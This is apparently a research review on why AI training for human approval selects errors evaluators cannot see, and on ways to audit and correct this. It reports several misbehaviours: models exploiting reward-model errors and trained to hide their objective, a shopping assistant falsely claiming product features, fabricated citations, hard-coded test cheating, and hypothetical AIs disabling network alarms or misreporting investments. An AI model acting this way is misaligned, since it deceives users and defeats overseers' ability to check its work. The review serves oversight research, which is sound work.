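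An evaluator can't solve this problem by being more suspicious. In another of their examples, the agent installs NumPy, a mathematics library, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If the evaluator trusts an empty log, training favors skipping the installation, because that can't produce an error message. If she distrusts it, training favors a long, detailed log that she would rather not read. No level of trust makes a quiet installation look best, because if it succeeds it leaves the same empty log as doing nothing, and if it fails it leaves an error.

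A developer who knew exactly what evaluators infer from each log could correct for those inferences. In four small simulations, this correction led to the best policy three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction failed in a version of the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the developer can't learn from the ratings how much the evaluator minds the messages being off. The correction is also far from practical, since nobody has a full account of what a real evaluator believes.

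### When the AI has information that the evaluator lacks

Christiano described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of informed oversight. An overseer might want an AI to paint original pictures, but she can't recognize a copy of a painting she has never seen. The AI may have learned that painting during training, so the information she needs may be inside the system she is judging.

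Arbital's *Informed oversight* shows that an evaluator can miss an AI's errors even when she is more capable than the AI. Suppose an AI solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and gives her only some of the numbers. She can solve the puzzle too, but she will probably find a different solution, so she can't tell whether the AI's numbers are part of a correct one. In general, maximizing approval is the same as doing the task well only if the rating estimates quality as well as the AI could using everything it knows. If the AI can predict where the rating is wrong, it can get a higher rating by doing the task worse.

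In the Sudoku case, the AI can prove its answer by showing the rest of the solution. In another of Arbital's examples, the evaluator wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Decoding a message would prove that a picture has one, but there is no short proof that a picture has none. A commenter on the page points out this difference and asks how to get an AI to reveal evidence against its own output. Rewarding the AI for such evidence can backfire, because it may then choose outputs that give it a lot of evidence to reveal.

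Christiano argued that if the evaluator refused to approve anything whose merits she couldn't see for herself, the developer would lose much of the benefit of a capable AI, because some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. The evaluator also can't sort actions into ones she understands and ones she doesn't, because nearly every action has consequences of both kinds.

Another proposal is to show the evaluator the AI's thought processes as well as its output. This requires her to understand how the AI thinks, and it may still not be enough, because training can exploit a weakness in her evaluation even if the AI has no information about it. For example, if evaluators rarely test programs on large inputs, a model that has never learned how people test can still come to write programs that fail on large inputs, and its reasoning would contain no plan to fool the evaluator.

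### Hidden errors in imitators and obvious ones in optimizers

An imitator's errors can be as hard to detect as errors selected by training for approval if the demonstrator and the evaluator share a misconception. Suppose a programmer believes that every year divisible by four is a leap year. Her code treats 1900 as a leap year, which it wasn't, and an imitator trained on her code makes the same mistake. She will miss the mistake when she reviews the imitator's work, and so will any colleague who shares her belief.

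But an imitator makes the leap-year error about as often as the programmer does, and it also makes slips that she would recognize. Her reviews are therefore still some evidence of how reliable the imitator is overall. After strong selection, they are very little evidence of reliability, because selection has removed the slips and left the leap-year error.

Some selected errors, however, are easy for a person to see, because training for approval usually selects against a reward model, which can make mistakes that no evaluator would. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case at Anthropic. They gave a language model invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong in the dish. Then they trained the model with a simulated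 reward that actually had 47 of these errors. The model learned to add chocolate to recipes, recommend movies for no reason and mention the populations of countries in parentheses. It also exploited the other five errors, which training had never rewarded.

A person who asks for a lasagna recipe and gets one with chocolate will notice. Human review helps here because training selected the error against the reward model rather than against a person. Retraining the reward model on new human ratings should make such crude errors rarer, but not the errors that people accept. A developer who has fixed many obvious problems therefore shouldn't assume that the remaining ones will be as easy to spot.

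### Checks with different blind spots

To find errors that an evaluator accepts, the developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the evaluator's judgment. The simplest is to use tasks with known answers and measure how often the evaluator approves wrong ones. The wrong answers have to come from the approval optimizer itself. Ann catches 80 percent of the imitator's errors but almost none of the optimizer's, so a developer who tested her only on the imitator's errors would trust her reviews of the optimizer too much. Also, only some tasks have known answers. Career questions don't, and a model that does well on programming problems may still give bad career advice.

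A check also stops being independent once the developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose an audit catches a flawed model 80 percent of the time, and the developer retrains from scratch whenever a model fails. If 20 versions are all flawed, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one passes. This process selects a model with a flaw that the audit misses, just as training selected outputs with errors that Ann couldn't see. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of both training and model selection.

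An untimed review removes blind spots caused by haste, and an expert review removes those caused by missing knowledge. Neither helps with a mistake that the whole profession makes, and an expert who sees only the log will still miss a hidden installation failure. A reviewer with a restricted view needs to see the rest of what happened. Since this is expensive, Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few ratings based on a full view with many cheaper ones based on a partial view.

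Later outcomes can also expose an error that everyone approved, as when a bridge collapses after reviewers accepted its design. But some outcomes take decades, and luck affects many of them, so a good decision can turn out badly. Someone also has to observe the outcome, and an AI may be able to influence what that person sees. Lang and colleagues imagine a system that manages someone's investments and reports that they are growing when they aren't. Christiano describes an AI that defends a computer network and gets a high rating whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. Disabling the alarms would earn that rating as reliably as stopping the attackers. These hypothetical examples show that an outcome is an independent check only if the AI can't affect how people measure it.

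### Auditing the model itself

An audit can look for the cause of a model's behavior instead of judging its outputs one by one. Marks and colleagues tested this in a game using their model with the 52 errors, which they had also trained not to reveal why it behaved as it did. Four teams who knew nothing about its training had to explain its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list related behaviors.

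Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, including the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the largest data set. All three found those documents and worked out the explanation. The fastest success came from a single researcher, who took 90 minutes using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. One feature that was active when the model read a sentence about a worrying AI was linked to the documents about reward models.

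The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, spent more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the explanation and identified less than 15 percent of the related behaviors. Even crude errors can be hard to list from conversations alone because the model adds chocolate, for example, only when someone asks for a recipe.

The successes are weaker evidence that reading a model's internals helps than they first seem. Marks and colleagues later searched the training data by meaning, using the sentence that the fastest researcher had given the model, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. A developer with the data therefore wouldn't have needed to look inside the model. In further tests, the internal features led to relevant documents in some cases where this kind of search failed, for instance when the starting point was only an example of the odd behavior. But those tests weren't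 blind, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

The game may also have been unusually easy because the training data included texts that described each error. There would be no such texts about a blind spot that nobody had noticed. For example, thousands of ratings might reflect the fact that reviewers don't test large inputs, but searching the data for a description of that habit would find nothing if no one had written about it.

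Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. After it was trained to conceal its objective, the model almost never revealed it under automated questioning. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation also failed, as did having it complete a text about a strangely behaving assistant. In the original study, these two methods had exposed relevant information in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively.

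Looking inside the model was more promising. Using a sparse autoencoder that hadn't been trained on the invented documents or on this version of the model, Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that was active when the model exploited various errors, for example by recommending movies or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might not have recognized what it represented. The researchers didn't run a game with teams to find out.

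*AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing methods on a larger set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviors. An automated investigator did best with tools that only required prompting the model, although tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. Models that learned their behavior from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. This is another reason to think the original game was easier than a realistic audit.

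Researchers planted the behavior in all of these studies, so they knew what a successful audit should find. An error that evaluators accept may have no accompanying odd habit to prompt an investigation and no written description in the data. Methods that work on planted behaviors may not work on errors like this, as Wen and colleagues' probe illustrates.

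## Is an AI's dishonesty copied from people or learned because it wins approval?

A false statement that gets past reviewers can come from either stage of a model's training, when it learns to imitate people or when it is optimized for approval. Suppose an assistant on a used-car website tells a buyer that a car runs well, although its records list an engine fault. It may have learned to do this from sellers' listings, or from buyers who gave good news higher ratings. If it learned this from the ratings, correcting the listings won't help much.

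"Dishonesty" in a model can mean at least three things. The model might repeat a *misconception*, a falsehood that many people believe. It might reproduce *deception* of the kind people practice on purpose, such as a seller's silence about a fault. Or it might produce a *pleasing falsehood*, saying what the evaluator likes to hear whether or not it is true, and sycophancy is the best-known example of this. All three can occur without the model intending anything.

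### What copying and approval predict

An ideal imitator repeats a misconception about as often as the writers it learned from. It does so almost regardless of who is listening or whether anyone will check, because people who believe a falsehood see no reason to hide it. By contrast, people fit their lies to the listener and lie less when they expect to get caught, and an ideal imitator copies these patterns too. It also copies flattery, which people also adjust to their audience.

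An AI trained to win approval produces more of any falsehood that evaluators score higher than the truth. Its honesty therefore depends on whether evaluators checked its claims during training. If they checked only in certain situations, the AI may learn to be truthful only in those.

| Falsehood and source | How often it occurs | Varies with the listener's beliefs | Falls when checking is likely | Grows with optimization pressure |
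|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception, copied | As often as writers state it | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Misconception, approved | More if evaluators share it, less if they know better | Yes, if evaluators favored the user's belief | Yes, if evaluators checked | Yes, if evaluators share it |
| Deception, copied | As often as people deceive in that situation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception, approved | More if evaluators miss it, less if they catch it | Yes | Yes, if evaluators checked | Yes, if evaluators miss it |
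| Pleasing falsehood, copied | As often as people flatter in that situation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pleasing falsehood, approved | More wherever it scores higher than the truth | Yes | Yes, if evaluators checked | Yes |

A model that lies selectively may have learned to do so from people, without any training for approval. Suppose sellers hide a known fault from 30 percent of buyers who come alone and 5 percent of those who bring a mechanic. An ideal imitator of these sellers hides it at the same rates. The developer then trains the imitator for approval with a KL penalty. Buyers who come alone score a hidden fault 1 point higher than an admitted one, and buyers with a mechanic score it 1 point lower. At an optimization pressure of 1, the model hides the fault from 54 percent of buyers who come alone and 2 percent of those with a mechanic. At a pressure of 3, the figures are 90 percent and 0.3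 percent. Both the imitator and the optimizer lie less when someone is likely to check, so the best evidence of what the ratings added is how the frequency of lying changes with optimization pressure.

### Misconceptions in the training text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the classic evidence for copying. It tests models on questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Larger models generally gave more false answers than smaller ones, and the large models of the time were much less truthful than people. Lin and colleagues called these answers *imitative falsehoods* and thought that making models bigger was unlikely to fix them. The trend with size fits imitation, since a model that predicts human text better will also predict human mistakes better.

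The result describes the imitative models of 2021, but developers now train their models much further. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that this further training changed the accuracy of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by up to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, compared with a few points on three other tests. How often a model repeats misconceptions therefore depends on more than its size. High scores today are also hard to interpret, because the questions have been public for five years and may now be in the training text.

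### Sycophancy before approval training

If sycophancy comes only from training for approval, a *pretrained* model, which has only learned to predict text, shouldn't show it. Early tests gave conflicting results. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The writer nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy.

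Yao and colleagues looked for the origin by testing 13 versions of open models from five families, from pretrained models to finished assistants. They used multiple-choice questions and inserted suggestions such as "I think the answer is B". For each question, they measured how strongly the model favored its own answer over the suggested one, and how much of this lead the suggestion removed:

$$\text{lead} = \ln \frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}$$
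$$\text{push} = \text{lead before} - \text{lead after}$$

If a model gives its own answer a probability of 80 percent and B a probability of 10 percent, its answer leads by ln 8, or about 2.1. A suggestion that pushes the model toward B by 1.5 leaves the answer unchanged, but would reverse a lead of 1. Training after pretraining multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. A finished assistant may therefore change its answer less often than the pretrained model, even though suggestions influence it just as much.

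Suggestions swayed every pretrained model, and a professor's opinion swayed it more than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family and data set, and in 196 of 200 cases the result went in the same direction for the finished assistant as for its pretrained version. This deference therefore seems to come from ordinary text, where professors are usually a better guide than unreliable strangers. Part of the effect comes from mentioning an option at all rather than from deference, since writing "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

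The models behaved differently when the objection came after their answer. After the reply "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers, but every version with further training changed them more often than its pretrained counterpart. Finished assistants typically changed more than half of the correct answers they had been least confident in, and 6 to 52 percent of those they had been most confident in. Naming an alternative changed even more answers. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52 percent of correct answers when it came before the question, and 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply.

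Models already gave in under pressure after training on example answers, before any training on preferences, even though giving in looks like something they learn by being rated. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage.

Training on example answers is imitation, so the models may have been copying polite people who back down when someone objects. But many such examples now come from other models, which may have become sycophantic through approval training.

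These results cover fairly small models that answered with a single letter. They also conflict with a 2026 study by Genadi and colleagues. According to Yao and colleagues, that study found that pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested a different kind of pressure, in which three other AI models argue for the same wrong answer. Across four model families, the pretrained version gave in at least as often as the chat version in 10 of 12 comparisons. They conclude that later training partly protects models against this pressure instead of causing them to give in.

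In the main test of Kumarappan and Mujoo, the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave in on 76 percent of the questions it had answered correctly and with confidence. When the arguments appeared as unnamed viewpoints, without a closing line saying that all three agreed, it gave in on 36 percent. Restoring that line raised the figure to 81 percent. This is probably closer to following a consensus than to flattery. A text that presents three sources in agreement usually goes on to agree with them, so a model that predicts text would tend to do the same.

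### What evaluators reward

The first evidence that an AI learns dishonesty because it wins approval comes from human ratings of its answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Evaluators also favored truthful answers, other things being equal, so the ratings rewarded truthfulness as well as agreement with the user.

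An answer that matches the user's beliefs may of course be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

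| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was thus reasonable. The exception in the table is Chatbot Arena, where users favored agreement most when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. They rate answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers only imagined having written the request. This may explain part of the difference, though the data sets also differ in other ways. Community Alignment's annotators, who are in five countries, slightly favored correction when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

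A preference in the data doesn't show how training on that data will affect a model, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a training experiment. An AI judge scored the answers of a small chat model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, according to written instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, one set of instructions emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite. Another AI model wrote the instructions from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, yet the instructions for social harmony included rewarding answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

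After 10 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 percentage points more common in models trained to show the values than in models trained to show their opposites. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. Both groups had the same starting model and prompts, so the reward must have caused the difference. The difference also grew with training, as the approval account predicts.

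But the effect was small. Even the models trained toward the opposites agreed inappropriately in 37 percent of cases. The researchers had also chosen values likely to produce an effect, and when they tested 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. Most of the inappropriate agreement must have had another cause, perhaps the training that had already made Llama a chat model.

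In a further test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The models therefore adjusted their answers to the user, but a model imitating people who flatter would do that too.

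### A shopping assistant that says yes

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger effect. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for the truth. The researchers tested language models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction. A shopper asks for a product with a certain feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant can read the product records, but the shopper can see only the prices.

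The test used 1,200 shopping scenarios in three versions each, in which the records said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it lacked the feature, or left the matter open. The table shows how often Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, claimed that the product had it:

| Records | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
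| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across the three versions, the assistant's share of positive claims rose from 40 to 83 percent. Llama 2, an older model, changed in much the same way. In one example, the records didn't specify the type of screen on two televisions. The assistant told the shopper so before RLHF, but afterward it suggested that both might offer the deeper blacks and more vibrant colors of the screen the shopper wanted.

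Liang and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement as its belief. Their *Bullshit Index* is

$$\text{index} = 1 - |r|$$

where r is the correlation between the model's belief in a statement and whether it asserts that statement to the user. A model that says what it believes has an r near 1 and an index near 0, even if it believes a misconception. One that always says the opposite of what it believes has an r near −1, so its index is also near 0. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become indifferent to the truth more than confused about it.

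The index distinguishes pleasing falsehoods from misconceptions, but not always from deception. A dishonest seller, for example, tells the truth about good features and lies about bad ones, so he says yes to almost every question, and his answers barely depend on his beliefs. His index would be high even though he pays close attention to the truth.

The assistant's false claims before RLHF may have come from human sales talk, but the large increase came from training for satisfaction. Because shoppers couldn't see the records, an honest "I don't know" probably looked less helpful than a false yes. Training with evaluators who could read the records would show how much of the increase came from shoppers' inability to check the answers.

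On a broader test with 100 kinds of assistant, the same training raised the rates of four misleading styles by only 8 to 10 percentage points. These styles included empty rhetoric and true statements that omit something crucial. An AI judge labeled the responses, and people who labeled a sample hardly agreed on which ones fit these styles, so these figures are less certain than those for false claims about products.

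### Fake citations

Language models often cite papers and court cases that don't exist. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models do this because evaluators reward answers that look well sourced and rarely check the sources. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

The study compared 12 open models, four from each of three families: a pretrained model, a version trained on example answers, one also trained on preferences, and the final release. Each model answered 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific research or medicine. A third of the questions have well-known sources, a third have only obscure ones, and a third have none. Every question came in four forms: plain, with a request for at least two citations, with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better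 than a wrong citation, and with a request for a longer answer but no mention of sources. The study checked the roughly 41,000 citations in the answers using databases and an AI judge with web access.

Naboulsi had four hypotheses:

- Later training stages would increase fabrication most on questions with obscure sources, where a model is unlikely to remember the right one and is tempted to invent it.
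- Asking for citations would increase fabrication more in models with later training than in pretrained ones.
- A probe reading a model's internal activations could distinguish fabricated citations from real ones.
- A simple rater that looked only at surface features of citations, and never at whether they exist, would prefer the finished models' answers.

The data did not support the first hypothesis. On questions with obscure sources, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8 percent in pretrained models to 56.7 percent in final releases. But it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources, and more slowly on those with no sources. With 12 models, the study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised this chance to 83 percent. The effect still did not appear, and the estimate was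 slightly in the opposite direction.

The prompt made a large difference, as Naboulsi had predicted. Asking for citations lowered fabrication from 9.0 to 0.8 percent in the pretrained models and raised it from 34.2 to 73.7 percent in the trained models. Asking for a longer answer led to fabrication in only about 45 percent of the trained models' answers, so length wasn't the main reason for the rise. The drop in the pretrained models doesn't show that they were more careful, because they seldom cited anything. In a pretrained version of Qwen2.5, one of the three added models, however, asking for citations raised fabrication from 48 to 72 percent.

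The probe could tell fabricated citations from real ones when Naboulsi trained it on other citations, scoring 0.886 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than guessing. The test used only one 8-billion-parameter model, and Naboulsi stresses that the result doesn't show the model "knows" a citation is fake.

The simple rater chose the finished models' answers in 86 percent of comparisons, but in only 52 percent, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. The rater had been rewarding the number of citations, not how plausible they looked.

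Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may result from reward hacking but that the study doesn't prove it. The study compared existing models without changing the reward any of them received, and ordinary instruction-following could explain the prompt's effect. Naboulsi makes no claim about deliberate deception or closed commercial models. The study's absolute figures are also uncertain, because the AI judge caught only about 78 percent of the citations that Naboulsi, the only human checker, identified as fabricated.

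Most of the increase in fabricated citations was already there after training on example answers. The odds of one were then 10 times as high as in the pretrained models, and preference training raised them to 17 times as high. Imitation may therefore be the main source, even if no demonstrator ever invented a citation. A person who writes a well-sourced answer has looked the sources up. A model trained on such answers learns that a good answer contains references, but it can't look them up and may not remember them, so it produces something that resembles a reference.

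### An experiment that could separate the sources

Testing a model after every stage of training shows when a falsehood appears, but not why. If the model becomes sycophantic while learning from example answers, it might have copied the sycophancy from people or from an earlier AI optimized for approval. A developer could rule out the earlier AI by having people write all the examples without AI help.

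Testing the approval stage requires comparing evaluators. The developer could train several copies of the same imitator, each on ratings from a different group. Some evaluators would share the user's false belief and others wouldn't. Within each group, half would see the question and the user's opinion, and half would see only the question. If evaluators reward a falsehood because they believe it, hiding the user's opinion will make little difference. If they reward it to be kind, evaluators who know it is false will favor it only when they can see that the user believes it.

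Suppose the imitator gives the false answer 30 percent of the time. Evaluators who believe the false answer prefer it to the true one in 70 percent of comparisons, and evaluators who don't believe it prefer it in 20 percent. At an optimization pressure of 1, training on the believers' ratings raises the rate of false answers to 50 percent, while training on the others' ratings lowers it to about 10 percent. At a pressure of 3, the rates are about 84 percent and 0.7 percent. The model copied the initial 30 percent rate from people, and training for each group's approval caused the changes from it.

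Existing studies cover parts of this design. Yao and colleagues compared training stages, as did Naboulsi. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward while keeping the model and prompts fixed, but they used an AI as the judge, so their experiment doesn't show what training on human ratings would have added.

### When bad examples spread

An imitator can be expected to lie about as often as its demonstrators only in situations like those in the demonstrations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model on examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. It didn't occur when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

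Both sets of examples taught the model to write insecure code, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Possibly, an imitator also learns what kind of person would write the examples. Someone who secretly gives people insecure code is probably dishonest about other things too, unlike a teacher who supplies it on request. The model might then imitate a generally dishonest person, even though it saw only one kind of bad behavior. A developer who finds a single deceptive habit in the demonstrations therefore can't assume that the model will copy only that habit.

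Rewarding a model for bad behavior in some situations can also lead it to misbehave in others. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model in 80 environments where it could exploit the scoring. The model then misbehaved far beyond those environments, yet it looked as well-behaved as before in a standard audit. Broad dishonesty therefore doesn't prove that a model learned from dishonest people.

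### What to change

A developer can reduce copied misconceptions by using demonstrations from people who know the truth, or evaluators who recognize the falsehood. The developer can reduce copied deception by removing dishonest examples or labeling them as dishonest, so that the model associates them with dishonest writers. Telling the model that someone will check its answer might also help, since people lie less when they expect to be checked, but the model could remain just as deceptive when nobody mentions checking.

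Reducing pleasing falsehoods requires changing what evaluators see or reward. In the shopping example, evaluators could read the product records before rating an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, then reweighting it so that it doesn't favor agreement when the user is wrong. They also suggest withholding user profiles from the model when a question calls for a factual correction.

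Reducing fake citations may require changes at both stages of training. Naboulsi recommends checking that a source exists before rewarding an answer for citing it. If the habit comes from imitation, the demonstrations should also include examples of admitting to having no source, especially on topics where the model can't remember one. Prompting can also help. When the model was told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68 to 32 percent.

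## Does better oversight correct errors faster through demonstrations or through ratings?

Suppose again that a base policy gives correct answers 80 percent of the time, visibly wrong ones 15 percent and convincing errors 5 percent. The overseer used to prefer convincing errors to correct answers, but she takes a course and learns to recognize half of those errors. She can then correct the demonstrations, and the developer can retrain the imitator on them. Or she can rate the model's answers again, and the developer can select answers by the new ratings.

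If the overseer corrects all the demonstrations, convincing errors fall from 5 to 2.5 percent of the imitator's answers. But if only a tenth of the training data is corrected, they fall only to 4.75 percent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5). Better demonstrations help in proportion to their share of the data. The developer can increase that share by repeating the corrected examples or, as in DAgger, by collecting new ones where the imitator goes wrong.

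Once a reward model has learned the new ratings, it gives a low score to any answer with an error the overseer now recognizes, including answers nobody has rated. But 2.5 percent of all answers contain convincing errors that she still misses. These answers continue to score higher than correct ones, so best-of-N sampling picks one whenever there is one among the N samples.

| Method | Convincing errors before | Convincing errors after | Share removed |
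|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, all data corrected | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Imitator, a tenth of the data corrected | 5% | 4.75% | 5% |
| Best-of-4 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 48% |
| Best-of-16 | 56% | 33% | 41% |
| Best-of-100 | 99% | 92% | 7% |

With four candidates, nearly all of the improvement remains, but with 100 almost none does. To lower the best-of-16 error rate to 5 percent, the overseer would have to recognize about 94 percent of the convincing errors instead of half.

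If she also fixes visible errors while correcting the demonstrations, an imitator trained only on corrected data is wrong 2.5 percent of the time in total, compared with 9.7 percent for best-of-4 with the new ratings. But correcting all the demonstrations may be too expensive, and if she corrects less than about 59 percent of them, best-of-4 makes fewer errors. Best-of-16 does worse than even the uncorrected imitator, which is wrong 20 percent of the time.

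### What the overseer has to be able to do

An overseer has to know how to do a task to correct a demonstration of it, but she only has to notice that something is wrong to lower a rating. A person who can't cook can still send back a burnt meal. Judging is often quicker too. In one study described below, people had one to two minutes to write an answer but only 30 to 60 seconds to compare two. But a comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a demonstration contains a complete answer.

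An overseer who can judge the task but can't do it can improve the demonstrations by discarding those she knows are wrong. In the example, out of every 100 answers, this leaves 80 correct ones and 2.5 convincing errors, so about 3 percent of the remaining data is wrong. Her preference for convincing errors does no further harm, because she only rejects answers and doesn't search for the ones she likes best. However, this filtering may remove most of the answers to hard questions, and the imitator would then learn little about them.

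### The same kind of feedback, used both ways

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, compared two uses of the same kind of feedback. They started with imitators trained on unreliable demonstrations and collected unreliable comparisons between answers. One use was DPO, which trains the model directly on comparisons. The other was their own method, *iterative label refinement*, which uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

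1. The developer splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each.
2. Each model writes new answers to the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. An evaluator compares each new answer with the existing demonstration. If the new answer wins, it can replace the demonstration, up to a limit of 15 percent of the data per round.
4. The developer trains a new imitator from scratch on the updated data.

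In most of the experiments, a small language model supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for a larger one. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The imitators outperformed their supervisors, as in earlier work on weak-to-strong generalization, but still copied many errors. In all four settings, label refinement then improved the imitators more than DPO, which helped little or not at all.

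Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results under unreliable comparisons to the KL penalty. DPO needed a strong penalty to avoid overoptimization, but a strong penalty also keeps the model close to an imitator that has learned many errors. Label refinement can change the model much more because it retrains from scratch. On the mathematics task, when the comparisons came from a judge who always chose the better answer, DPO worked well, and a weaker penalty gave better results.

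The researchers repeated the comparison with paid workers, who wrote answers to 1,000 instructions under time pressure. Workers then made 1,000 quick comparisons for each method in each of two rounds. Label refinement again improved the model more, while DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly at first and then leveled off. One worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a kind of unmapped woodland. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation, which replaced the original in the training data.

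These results may not apply to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which the study didn't test. Label refinement also applies some optimization pressure. In the opening example, suppose the imitator copies its data perfectly and every preferred answer replaces the old one. One round then has the same effect as best-of-2, two rounds the same as best-of-4, and four rounds the same as best-of-16. If the overseer hasn't yet taken her course, four rounds would raise convincing errors to 56 percent of the demonstrations. The limit of 15 percent per round slows this increase but doesn't prevent it.

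### Describing a flaw instead of correcting it

Sometimes an overseer knows what is wrong with the demonstrations but lacks the resources to fix them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that adding an instruction that asks for the flaw during training, then leaving it out afterward, can help. In one experiment, they trained a small model on programs that passed the one test in the prompt by hard-coding its answer. The training prompts asked for this hard-coding, for instance with "Your code should only work on the provided test case".

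The model cheated less than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training, even though every program in its training data cheated. It may have learned the syntax and required format from them while treating the cheating as something to do on request. This resembles the earlier finding that training on insecure code did not make a model broadly malicious when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code.

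The method also reduced sycophancy, although small changes in wording mattered. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the user's solution to a mathematics problem was always correct and the model praised it. A model trained this way tends to agree with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions that asked for praise reduced the praise but mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong solutions.

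As with a penalty on agreement, the developer has to know about the flaw in advance, but nobody has to find it in individual examples, so the method takes little work. Wichers and colleagues warn that it may become less effective with longer training, and two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when told to. A second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, found that the unwanted behavior rarely appeared by default but was easy to bring back with a prompt such as "You are evil". The training had made the flaw depend on the prompt, whereas corrected demonstrations would not have taught it at all.

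### AI critics

Developers can also improve ratings by giving evaluators an AI system that points out errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained such a system, called CriticGPT. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write critiques that would be rated highly. Because the raters knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good.

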